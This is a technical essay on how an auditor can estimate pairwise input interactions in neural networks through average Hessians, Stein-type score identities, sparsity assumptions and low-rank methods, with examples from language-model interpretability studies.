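Integration by parts explains the difference. For this uniform distribution, E[Xg(X)] = E[w(X)g′(X)], where w(x) = (3 − x²)/2. Applying this to each input in turn turns the moment formula into

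E[w(X₁)w(X₂) ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂]

This is a weighted average of the mixed partial. The weight w is 1.5 at the center of the range and 0 at its ends, so the formula underweights the inputs where this function's interaction is strongest.

An auditor can make the inputs independent by shuffling each column of the data separately before querying the network. Each input then keeps its own distribution, and an additive network can't produce a false pair. But the shuffled inputs may form combinations that never occur in reality, such as a height of two meters with a weight of 20 kilograms.

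### Replacing the Gaussian weight

We can correct the formula itself by replacing its Gaussian weights. Let q be the density of the inputs. If q and its slope fall to zero quickly enough, integrating by parts twice gives

E[f(X) · ∇²q(X)/q(X)] = ∫ f∇²q dx = ∫ q∇²f dx = E[∇²f(X)]

The matrix ∇²q/q is the second-order score. For a Gaussian it equals Σ⁻¹(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹, which gives Li's moment formula. For the parabola, the off-diagonal weight is x₁(1 + ε/2 − ε²/2), where ε = x₂ − x₁² + 1. With f = x₁, the average of f times this weight is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the false interaction disappears.

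The identity fails for the uniform example. A uniform density is flat inside its range and drops abruptly at the ends, so ∇²q/q is zero at every data point and the estimate is 0 instead of 3. Pixel values and percentages can have the same problem if their density doesn't fall to zero at the ends of the scale.

In 2017, Yang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Estimating High-dimensional Non-Gaussian Multiple Index Models via Stein's Lemma*, built an estimator on this identity. The second-order score can be extremely large even when the inputs themselves are well behaved, so they limit the influence of extreme observations. They clip Y at ±τ and each entry of the score matrix at ±τ², with τ growing as (n/log p)^(1/6). They then average the products of the clipped values and search for a k-dimensional subspace that involves few inputs. If only s inputs matter, the error is at most on the order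 of

s√(log p / n)

with high probability, which for fixed k is within a factor of about √s of the best possible rate.

The theorem is less useful for finding pairs than this rate suggests. It concerns directions, and it requires an average Hessian that is non-singular within the relevant subspace. It also assumes that the inputs are independent with one known, common density, and for such inputs the uncorrected formula already produces no false pairs. The theorem doesn't cover dependent inputs, although the identity allows them.

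Even with clipping, the theorem requires the sixth moment of the ordinary score, −∇ log q, to be finite. Yang and colleagues illustrate heavy-tailed scores with a gamma distribution of shape 5 and scale 0.2, which does not meet this condition. Its score is 5 − 4/x, whose sixth moment is infinite because the density falls only as x⁴ near zero.

*Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives another correction. The method reweights the data to represent a Gaussian population, estimates average gradients around many random centers, and combines their outer products. It recovers every relevant direction even when the average Hessian is singular, but it also requires a known density, which must be positive everywhere.

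Reweighting requires far more samples when there are many inputs. If 100 independent Gaussian inputs have standard deviation 1.2 and the target has standard deviation 1, the weighted sample is only about as informative as an unweighted sample 1/134 its size. An auditor who can query the network can avoid reweighting by drawing Gaussian inputs directly, which gives every query the same weight.

### Estimating the score

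Tian objects that the true density is rarely known, so an analyst has to estimate the score from data. Kernel methods are reliable in small samples and have error bounds at individual points, but their matrix computations become impractical in large samples. Neural networks can use large samples efficiently, but they are unstable in small ones and have no comparable pointwise bounds. Score estimation doesn't use Y, so unlabeled inputs help too. This suits an auditor, who may have millions of recorded inputs.

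Second-order scores are harder to estimate. If s = −∇ log q is the ordinary, first-order score, then

∇²q/q = ssᵀ − ∇s

Estimating the left side therefore involves multiplying estimated scores and differentiating an estimated score. A small error in s can have a large derivative. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1.

An auditor with access to the network's gradients has a better option. The first-order identity is E[s(X)h(X)] = E[∇h(X)]. Taking each partial derivative of f as h gives

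E[s(X)∇f(X)ᵀ] = E[∇²f(X)]

We can compute ∇f exactly from the network, so we only need to estimate the first-order score. The identity also works for ReLU networks if the right side includes the curvature at their kinks. For f = max(0, x₁ + x₂), integrating by parts over the half of the plane where x₁ + x₂ > 0 leaves only a boundary term, so every entry of the matrix is the density of X₁ + X₂ at zero, whether or not the inputs are Gaussian. SmoothHess uses the same identity but replaces the score of the data with the score of the Gaussian noise it adds.

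Errors in the estimated score still matter, but they are easier to bound here. If we first subtract the average gradient from ∇f, the error in entry (i, j) is at most the root-mean-square error in the estimated sᵢ times the standard deviation of ∂f/∂xⱼ.

Using the Gaussian score, Σ⁻¹(x − μ), without estimating anything already improves on the moment formula. The left side is then the matrix of slopes from a least-squares regression of each partial derivative on the inputs. A quadratic function has linear partial derivatives, so this regression recovers the Hessian exactly, whatever the distribution. The table compares the results for inputs 1 and 2.

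| f and inputs | True average | Moment formula | Moment formula, residuals | Slope of ∂f/∂x₁ on x₂ | Slope of ∂f/∂x₂ on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, parabola | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁³, parabola | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₁², t | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4x₁² + x₁x₂, t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁³x₂, uniform | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.8 |

The last two columns would agree if the score were correct, because a Hessian is symmetric. A disagreement larger than sampling error therefore indicates that the Gaussian score is unsuitable, as it does for both cubic functions here. Agreement doesn't prove the score correct. Averaging the matrix with its transpose, as SmoothHess does, would hide any disagreement, so an auditor should compare the two before averaging them.

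In *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian score with an estimated covariance for brain scans, arguing that standardized scanning and preprocessing make medical images more uniform than ordinary photographs. They report better predictions of cognitive test scores, but this doesn't establish that the scans are close to Gaussian. Their method uses first derivatives to estimate the filters in an image network's first layer, and it doesn't estimate interactions.

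### Does high dimension help?

A sum of many inputs is often close to Gaussian even if the inputs are not, so the problem might disappear in high dimensions. Hall and Li (1993) make a version of this argument in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*. They fix one direction and look for a second whose average projection, given the projection onto the first, is as nonlinear as possible. With many inputs, even this worst case is nearly linear for most choices of the first direction.

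This result covers only one of the two properties that pHd requires. Leeb proved the corresponding result for the conditional variance, under conditions that are easier to check. For example, independent inputs qualify if they have bounded densities and enough bounded moments. Leeb notes that the Gaussian was the only specific distribution Hall and Li showed to satisfy all their conditions. *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* (2014) extends the approximation from one direction to several.

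"Most directions" here means most directions chosen at random from the unit sphere. With 1,000 inputs, a random direction gives each input a weight of about 0.03 in absolute value, so no single input has much influence. An audit concerns individual inputs, and a direction that puts all its weight on one input is very unusual. If we add 998 independent Gaussian inputs to the parabola example, almost every random direction is well behaved, but the formula still gives an interaction of 0.5 between inputs 1 and 2. Training also selects a network's relevant directions, so we have no reason to expect them to resemble random ones.

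High dimension doesn't remove heavy tails either. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, study when most low-dimensional projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with different scales. Such a mixture need not be Gaussian. In the t distribution, which is one example, all the inputs share one random scale, so every projection has the same heavy tails however many inputs there are. Leeb's conditions exclude this case. A collection of photographs whose overall contrast varies widely could behave similarly, because contrast scales all the pixels together.

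The defense is also weaker for an auditor, who has large samples. Leeb warns that the error in an approximately correct model becomes apparent as the sample grows relative to the number of inputs.

### Evidence from a language model

A 2026 study of a language model gives some evidence about the effect of non-Gaussian data, though for first derivatives. It concerns the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method of reading a model's intermediate activations by averaging the derivatives of its final-layer activations with respect to them. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use Stein's lemma to show that if the intermediate activations are Gaussian, this average derivative equals the least-squares slope. Otherwise, the slope differs from the average derivative by

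E[(f(h) − E f(h)) r(h)ᵀ]

where h is the activation vector, f(h) is the resulting final-layer vector and r is the Gaussian score minus the true one.

They measured the errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. The non-Gaussian error and the error from approximating a nonlinear function by a linear one were both smaller in layers closer to the output. They offer this as an explanation for why the J-lens performs poorly in early layers.

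The result suggests that a Gaussian formula is least reliable for activations far from the output, but it doesn't show that later activations are closer to Gaussian. The difference above is zero for any linear function of h, whatever the distribution of h, and the part of the network after a late activation may be closer to linear because it has fewer layers.

The problem may also be worse for pHd than for first derivatives. With the raw response, the moment formula can give a nonzero interaction even for a linear function, as in the parabola example. For a smooth model, an auditor could measure the error directly by comparing the moment formula's result with the average of the exact Hessians at each layer.

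### Inputs with no density or no derivative

All the score-based corrections assume that the inputs have a density, but some inputs are confined to a thin surface. Neighboring pixels in a photograph, for example, largely determine one another, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. If the noise around the parabola has standard deviation 0.01, the second-order estimate for f = x₁ has a standard error of about 49 after a million queries, even if the auditor knows the exact density. The gradient version has a standard error of 0.1, or zero if we subtract the average gradient first.

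With no noise at all, X₂ = X₁² − 1 exactly, and the data no longer determine whether the inputs interact. Compare two networks:

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁³

Substituting x₂ = x₁² − 1 into g gives x₁, so the networks agree on every input that can occur. But the mixed partial is 0 for f and 1 for g. The moment formula gives 1 for both, which is correct for g only by coincidence. No method that uses only outputs on the curve can distinguish f from g. Differentiating each network gives the correct mixed partial, but their outputs differ only if an input leaves the curve, for instance because someone has tampered with it.

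Even the directions can be undefined. On this curve, x₁² equals x₂ + 1, so the same function can be written using x₁ alone or x₂ alone, and there is no smallest subspace for pHd to find. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by assuming a density that is positive everywhere, and they note that an open, convex set of possible inputs is also sufficient.

The moment formula can still be meaningful for categorical inputs, even though derivatives with respect to them don't exist. If all inputs are independent and two of them take only the values 0 and 1, the formula's entry for that pair is exactly the four-point contrast, averaged over the other inputs.

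Dependence between inputs also causes problems here. Analysts usually represent a category with several values by 0/1 indicators, at most one of which can equal 1. If three blood types are equally likely and the first two have indicators, the formula gives an interaction of −1 between them for the linear function that returns the first indicator. Using residuals corrects this, but the four-point contrast includes f(1, 1), the output for a patient with two blood types. The network may compute this output, but no patient data can show what it should be.

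When the inputs include both categories and numbers, Tang and colleagues suggest dividing the data into groups by category and analyzing each separately. Within a group, Ψ can describe interactions between the numerical inputs. To detect an interaction between a category and a number, the auditor can compare how the output responds to that number across groups. But the number of groups grows quickly as categorical inputs are added, and ten yes-or-no inputs produce 1,024.

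Tokens, the pieces of text that a language model receives, are also categories. The model converts each token into a vector, and an auditor can differentiate with respect to that vector, but almost all the points between token vectors correspond to no text. The auditor can avoid this by replacing whole tokens. To test whether a model combines "not" and "bad," the auditor can compare its scores for "not bad," "very bad," "not good" and "very good" in the same sentence. All four phrases occur in ordinary writing, so the comparison shows how the model behaves on realistic text. But replacing only one word of "Hong Kong" almost always produces text that was rare in the training data, so the measured interaction depends on how the model happens to handle such text.

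## Is the average Hessian of a trained network sparse?

The sparse penalized estimator assumes that few pairs of inputs interact. The weights of a trained network give little reason to expect this. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(wₖᵀx + bₖ)

where wₖ holds the weights from the inputs to hidden unit k, bₖ is the unit's bias and aₖ is its weight on the output. Each derivative with respect to an input brings out that input's weight, so

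H(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ″(wₖᵀx + bₖ) wₖwₖᵀ

Only the number in front of each matrix wₖwₖᵀ depends on x, so averaging over the inputs gives

Ψ = Σₖ cₖ wₖwₖᵀ, where cₖ = aₖ E[φ″(wₖᵀX + bₖ)]

The formula for ReLU networks has the same form, with the density at the kink in place of the average of φ″.

The entry of Ψ for inputs i and j is the sum of cₖwₖᵢwₖⱼ over all units. If the first-layer weights are dense, this sum can be zero only if its terms cancel. They can cancel exactly, as when the units ½(x₁ + x₂)² and ½(x₁ − x₂)² add up to x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction. But training would have to match the weights perfectly, so small leftover interactions are more likely.

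Suppose an untrained network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, its weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1/1,000, and every cₖ is 1. The diagonal entries of Ψ are then close to 1, while a typical off-diagonal entry is about 0.03 in magnitude. Each interaction is small, but a row contains 999 of them, and their squares sum to about the square of the diagonal entry.

In a deeper network, two inputs can interact even if no first-layer unit uses both, because later layers combine the units. The architecture can still limit which inputs interact. Torop and colleagues compared two convolutional networks whose units each process a short stretch of a breath recording. In one patient's recording, the network with shorter stretches had interactions mostly between nearby moments, while the one with longer stretches had interactions across much longer intervals.

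### Sparse and low-rank are different kinds of simplicity

A network with 20 hidden units and 1,000 inputs has a Ψ of rank at most 20, but all 499,500 pairs of inputs may interact. Ψ can also have high rank when few pairs interact, as these functions of 100 inputs show.

| f | Interacting pairs | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀ | 50 | 100 |
| (v·x)², no zero entries in v | 4,950 | 1 |

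The sparse estimator suits the first two functions and does badly on the third. As an example of the third, suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and every entry of v is 0.1, so that v has length 1. The Hessian is 2vvᵀ everywhere. Each entry is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector v.

In Tang and colleagues' theory, the penalty λ is a constant times √(log p / n). With a constant of 1 and 100 observations, λ is about 0.21. Since the inputs are uncorrelated, the estimator moves each entry toward zero by λ. Given the exact moments, it would set every entry of 0.02 to 0 and detect no interactions.

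A real sample would give a different wrong answer. The sampling error in each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some entries would exceed λ by chance. Even if the auditor knew the covariance exactly, the entries for roughly 600 of the 4,950 pairs would exceed λ, and more than a third of those would have the wrong sign.

The leading eigenvector does much better. We can measure its accuracy by the cosine of its angle with v, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.1 for a random direction. With 100 gradients and the SmoothHess formula, the cosine is about 0.9. With 100 function values, it is only about 0.4. (In this example, a single gradient would be enough, because every gradient is a multiple of v.)

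With about 11,500 observations, λ falls to 0.02. Around half of the pairs then remain in the estimate, with values shrunk almost to zero. Keeping nearly all of them takes about 65,000 observations. The leading eigenvector, estimated from function values alone, already has a cosine of 0.99 at 11,500. The theorem on estimation error also requires λ to be at least four times the largest sampling error in any entry. Meeting that requirement with λ below 0.02 would take more than a million observations.

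The error bound, of order q√(log p / n), is uninformative here because q, the number of nonzero entries, is p² = 10,000. With 100 observations and a constant of 1, the bound is about 2,100. The entries of Ψ add up to only 200, so an estimate of all zeros would have a smaller error than the bound. For functions of this form, the bound is informative only when n exceeds about p² log p / 4, whereas the number of observations needed to find the direction is proportional to p.

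### Does an auditor need to assume sparsity?

Tang and colleagues justify the sparsity assumption by arguing that scarce data can support accurate estimates of only a few interactions. An auditor who can query the network can generate more data, so they can apply the plain moment formula and add queries until the sampling error is small, whether or not Ψ is sparse.

But they still need a cutoff, because every estimated entry will differ from zero by chance. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the output has variance 1. Then each entry has a standard error of about 1/√n. The table gives the cutoff that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. It also gives the number of queries needed for a 98% chance of detecting an entry of 0.01, which accounts for a ten-thousandth of the output's variance.

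| Inputs | Pairs | Cutoff, in standard errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.4 | 410,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.3 | 540,000 |
| 150,000 | 11 billion | 6.9 | 800,000 |

The number of inputs has little effect on how many queries are needed. The size of the interaction matters far more, since detecting an entry of 0.001 takes 100 times as many queries. An auditor should therefore decide how small an interaction is worth finding before choosing the number of queries. This is better than fixing a cutoff by hand, as Mehrotra and colleagues do for image classifiers, because the sampling error then determines the risk of false alarms.

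The penalty can also make a dense network look simple. Suppose we change v in the example so that its first two entries are 0.5 and the other 98 are about 0.07. The interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is now 0.5, while no other pair exceeds about 0.07. With λ = 0.1 and exact moments, the estimator returns only the pair (1, 2). The other 4,949 pairs account for 86% of the variance from interactions, so an auditor who reads only the estimator's list would wrongly think it was nearly complete.

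The auditor can guard against this by building a quadratic function from the reported entries and measuring how much of the network's output it predicts on fresh queries. If it predicts much less than a quadratic built from all the entries, the omitted interactions matter collectively. In that case, the auditor might report the leading directions along with the pairs.

If only a few pairs of features interact, an auditor can find them with far fewer queries than there are pairs, as the algorithm of Tyagi and colleagues showed. But the auditor should check this sparsity rather than assume it, using queries that played no part in the search.

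### Sparse in which coordinates?

Whether Ψ is sparse also depends on the coordinates we use for the input. If x = Az for an invertible matrix A, the Hessian with respect to z is AᵀHA, which has the same rank as H but can have more or fewer zeros. For example, all 4,950 pairs of inputs interact in (v·x)², but if we use u = v·x as one coordinate, the function is just u². Every average Hessian is diagonal in the coordinates given by its eigenvectors, so calling it sparse is meaningful only if we chose the coordinates for some reason other than making it sparse.

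Individual pixels may not be the natural coordinates for an image classifier. Suppose a network multiplies the average brightness of one region by that of another, and each region has 100 pixels. Then 10,000 pairs of pixels interact, each with a mixed partial of 0.0001. A cutoff suited to individual pixels would miss all of them, but an auditor who treats each region's average brightness as one input would find a single interaction of size 1.

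The dimensions of a language model's token vectors are more arbitrary. Apart from complications such as normalization layers, we could rotate all the vectors and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing any output. The rotation would change the individual mixed partials and how many of them are zero. If each vector has 4,096 dimensions, two tokens share a block of about 17 million mixed partials. The sum of the squares in that block is a safer measure of whether the tokens interact, because rotations don't change it.

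Researchers also learn new coordinates for a model's internal activations, for example with sparse autoencoders. These small networks rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. *SCALAR* (2025) compares the sparsity of interactions under three autoencoder designs in a toy language model with 216,000 parameters. Such a comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only the coordinates.

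### Training penalties on interactions

If networks learn many interactions they don't need, a penalty during training should remove them without much loss of accuracy. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) tested this on small networks that predict California house prices from eight inputs. The penalty takes two training examples, swaps the value of one input between them, and computes the four-point contrast between that input and all the others together. It then adds the average squared contrast to the training loss.

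| Penalty strength | Average squared contrast | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |

A weak penalty removes 91% of the squared interaction while hardly affecting accuracy. Since the measure is squared, the typical size of a contrast falls by about 71%. Much of the interaction the original network had learned was evidently not needed for accuracy, but an audit of that network should still report it.

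The penalized networks are not sparse either. Di Cecco describes them as dense, with small but nonzero interactions of all orders. A squared penalty should produce this result, because it strongly shrinks large interactions but barely affects those already near zero.

It was also hard to predict which interactions would remain after training. In one run, the interactions of latitude and longitude had been the strongest, but the penalty cut them by factors of more than 1,300, while those of average occupancy fell only sixfold. Over 20 runs on four data sets, the rank correlation between an input's early and final interaction strength averaged 0.25. An auditor therefore can't substitute measurements from early in training, or from a similar network, for measurements on the finished one.

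Other methods build sparsity into the network. *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification* (2017) penalizes first-layer weights in groups, so training can drop whole inputs. If 20 of 1,000 inputs remain, at most 190 of the 499,500 pairs can interact, though all 190 may. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) gives single inputs their own subnetworks and puts interactions in a separate subnetwork, which training can switch off.

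*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes a test, on two medical data sets, of how much accuracy a network loses if it keeps only its main interactions. The procedure trains an ordinary network, detects its most important interactions, and trains a second network that can use only those. The second network combined inputs in groups of at most four, out of 8 inputs for diabetes and 13 for heart disease. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% for diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% for heart disease. A sparse model can therefore keep most of the accuracy on these small problems, but this doesn't mean that the original networks were sparse.

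### Evidence from language models

The most extensive measurements of sparsity come from methods that mask inputs instead of differentiating. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces some words or sentences in a text with a placeholder and records how the model's output changes. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the inputs. The term for a pair is a quarter of the four-point contrast between masking and keeping each input, averaged over all ways of masking the rest, as in pHd on a two-level factorial experiment. Unlike Ψ, the sum also includes terms for three or more inputs.

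A text of 1,000 words has far too many subsets to test individually. SPEX chooses masks that sort the terms into groups, so that each measurement gives one group's total. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one large term. When a group contains one, shifting the masks changes the sign of the group's total in a pattern that identifies the term's subset, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message. The longest texts needed 43,008 queries.

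The table compares SPEX with LIME, a method that uses only single-input effects. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output over random masks that each method reproduces. The inputs are words for the film reviews and for DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. The inputs are sentences for HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles.

| Task and number of inputs | Terms found | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
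|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The long reviews look very sparse. They contain more than 500,000 pairs of words, but 82 terms, including those for single words, reproduce 71% of the variation. The shortest reviews don't look sparse, since their terms make up an average of 37% of all possible subsets.

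For the longer DROP passages, SPEX leaves about half the variation unexplained. That half could come from many small interactions or from a few large ones that SPEX failed to find. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. It also used only 768 groups in these experiments, so it could hardly have separated thousands of large terms. The small number of terms is therefore partly a result of the method, and the R² is better evidence about sparsity.

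Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed about a tenth as many queries for equally accurate explanations. They fit decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracted the terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of terms on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on image captions. Interactions also tended to be hierarchical. When a subset of inputs had one of the largest terms, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one input did too.

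This hierarchy may favor pHd, because it suggests that interactions such as x₁x₂x₃, which has no pairwise terms under a standard Gaussian, are rare. But the way SPEX and ProxySPEX define their terms produces some of this hierarchy automatically. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Written as a sum of these terms, this rule has eight of equal size, one for each subset of the three words. The pairwise terms are real interactions under masking, so a second-order method would find them, but they don't establish that the model learned each pair separately.

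Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads, which move information between tokens, as inputs to switch off. In Llama-3.1-8B, interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the effect on accuracy in deeper layers. Not every task requires interactions, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method that ignores interactions found heads important to mathematics about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, although 500 is a tenth of the number that Butler and colleagues used.

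### When "few interactions" includes every pair

Other papers make broader claims about sparsity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds, in 20 samples, that a few interactions are large and many are near zero.

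These percentages refer to all subsets of the inputs. Ten words have 1,024 subsets but only 45 pairs, so 5% of the subsets could include every pair. The finding helps summarize a model's behavior on one prompt, but it is compatible with a completely dense Hessian.

The theory has the same limitation. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that well-trained networks usually encode few interactions. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) lists three conditions for this result:

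1. The network has no interactions among extremely many inputs.
2. Its average output falls steadily as we mask more inputs.
3. The fall is no faster than a certain power law.

A function that returns the square of the number of unmasked words meets all three. With 20 words, only 210 of about a million subsets have nonzero interactions, namely the 20 single words and all 190 pairs. The function is extremely sparse in this sense, even though every pair interacts. So neither the theory nor the measurements support the assumption that few pairs interact, which the penalized estimator needs.

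### The cost of a large Hessian

A network that takes standard ImageNet images, with 224 × 224 pixels and three color channels, has 150,528 inputs. Its input Hessian has about 23 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Torop and colleagues name this quadratic growth with the number of inputs as the main limitation of SmoothHess. They suggest estimating only the leading eigenvectors, but leave that to future work.

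This is possible because we can multiply the Hessian by a vector r without building the matrix. For a smooth network, we differentiate the scalar ∇f(x)ᵀr with respect to x to get Hr, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. We then average these products over many inputs with the same r to get Ψr. For a ReLU network, we can use SmoothHess's noise vectors δ, their covariance C and the gradients g, and average C⁻¹δ(gᵀr). Because gᵀr is a scalar, each sample requires work proportional to p instead of p².

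The simplest way to find the leading eigenvector is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and rescales it. Each step enlarges the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue relative to the others. It takes 20 steps to shrink the second component about a millionfold relative to the first if the two largest eigenvalues are 2 and 1, but about 270 steps if they are 2 and 1.9.

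The power method fails for the most basic interaction, x₁x₂, whose Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Multiplying (a, b) by the Hessian gives (b, a), and multiplying again gives (a, b), so the method alternates between the two vectors instead of converging. The Lanczos method avoids this by finding the best approximate eigenvectors in the span of all the vectors produced so far. For an average over 1,000 images, 50 Lanczos steps need 50,000 Hessian-vector products, while computing every row of every Hessian would take about 150 million.

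The leading eigenvectors can also give the individual entries of Ψ if the remaining eigenvalues are small. When we rebuild Ψ from its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, no entry is off by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue we left out. If that eigenvalue is 0.01, an entry of 0.05 in the rebuilt matrix must be a real interaction, apart from sampling error. This works well for (v·x)², where one eigenvector gives all 4,950 interactions. It fails for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀, because all 100 eigenvalues have the same absolute size and leaving out one can change an entry by as much as half its value.

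An auditor can check whether Ψ is close to low rank before choosing a method. If the entries of r are random signs, the squared length of Ψr is on average the sum of the squared entries of Ψ, which is also the sum of its squared eigenvalues. A few dozen random vectors give a rough estimate of this sum. If the leading eigenvectors account for nearly all of it, a low-rank description is adequate. Otherwise, the auditor can compute rows for the inputs they care most about, or try a sparse search and test its predictions on new queries.
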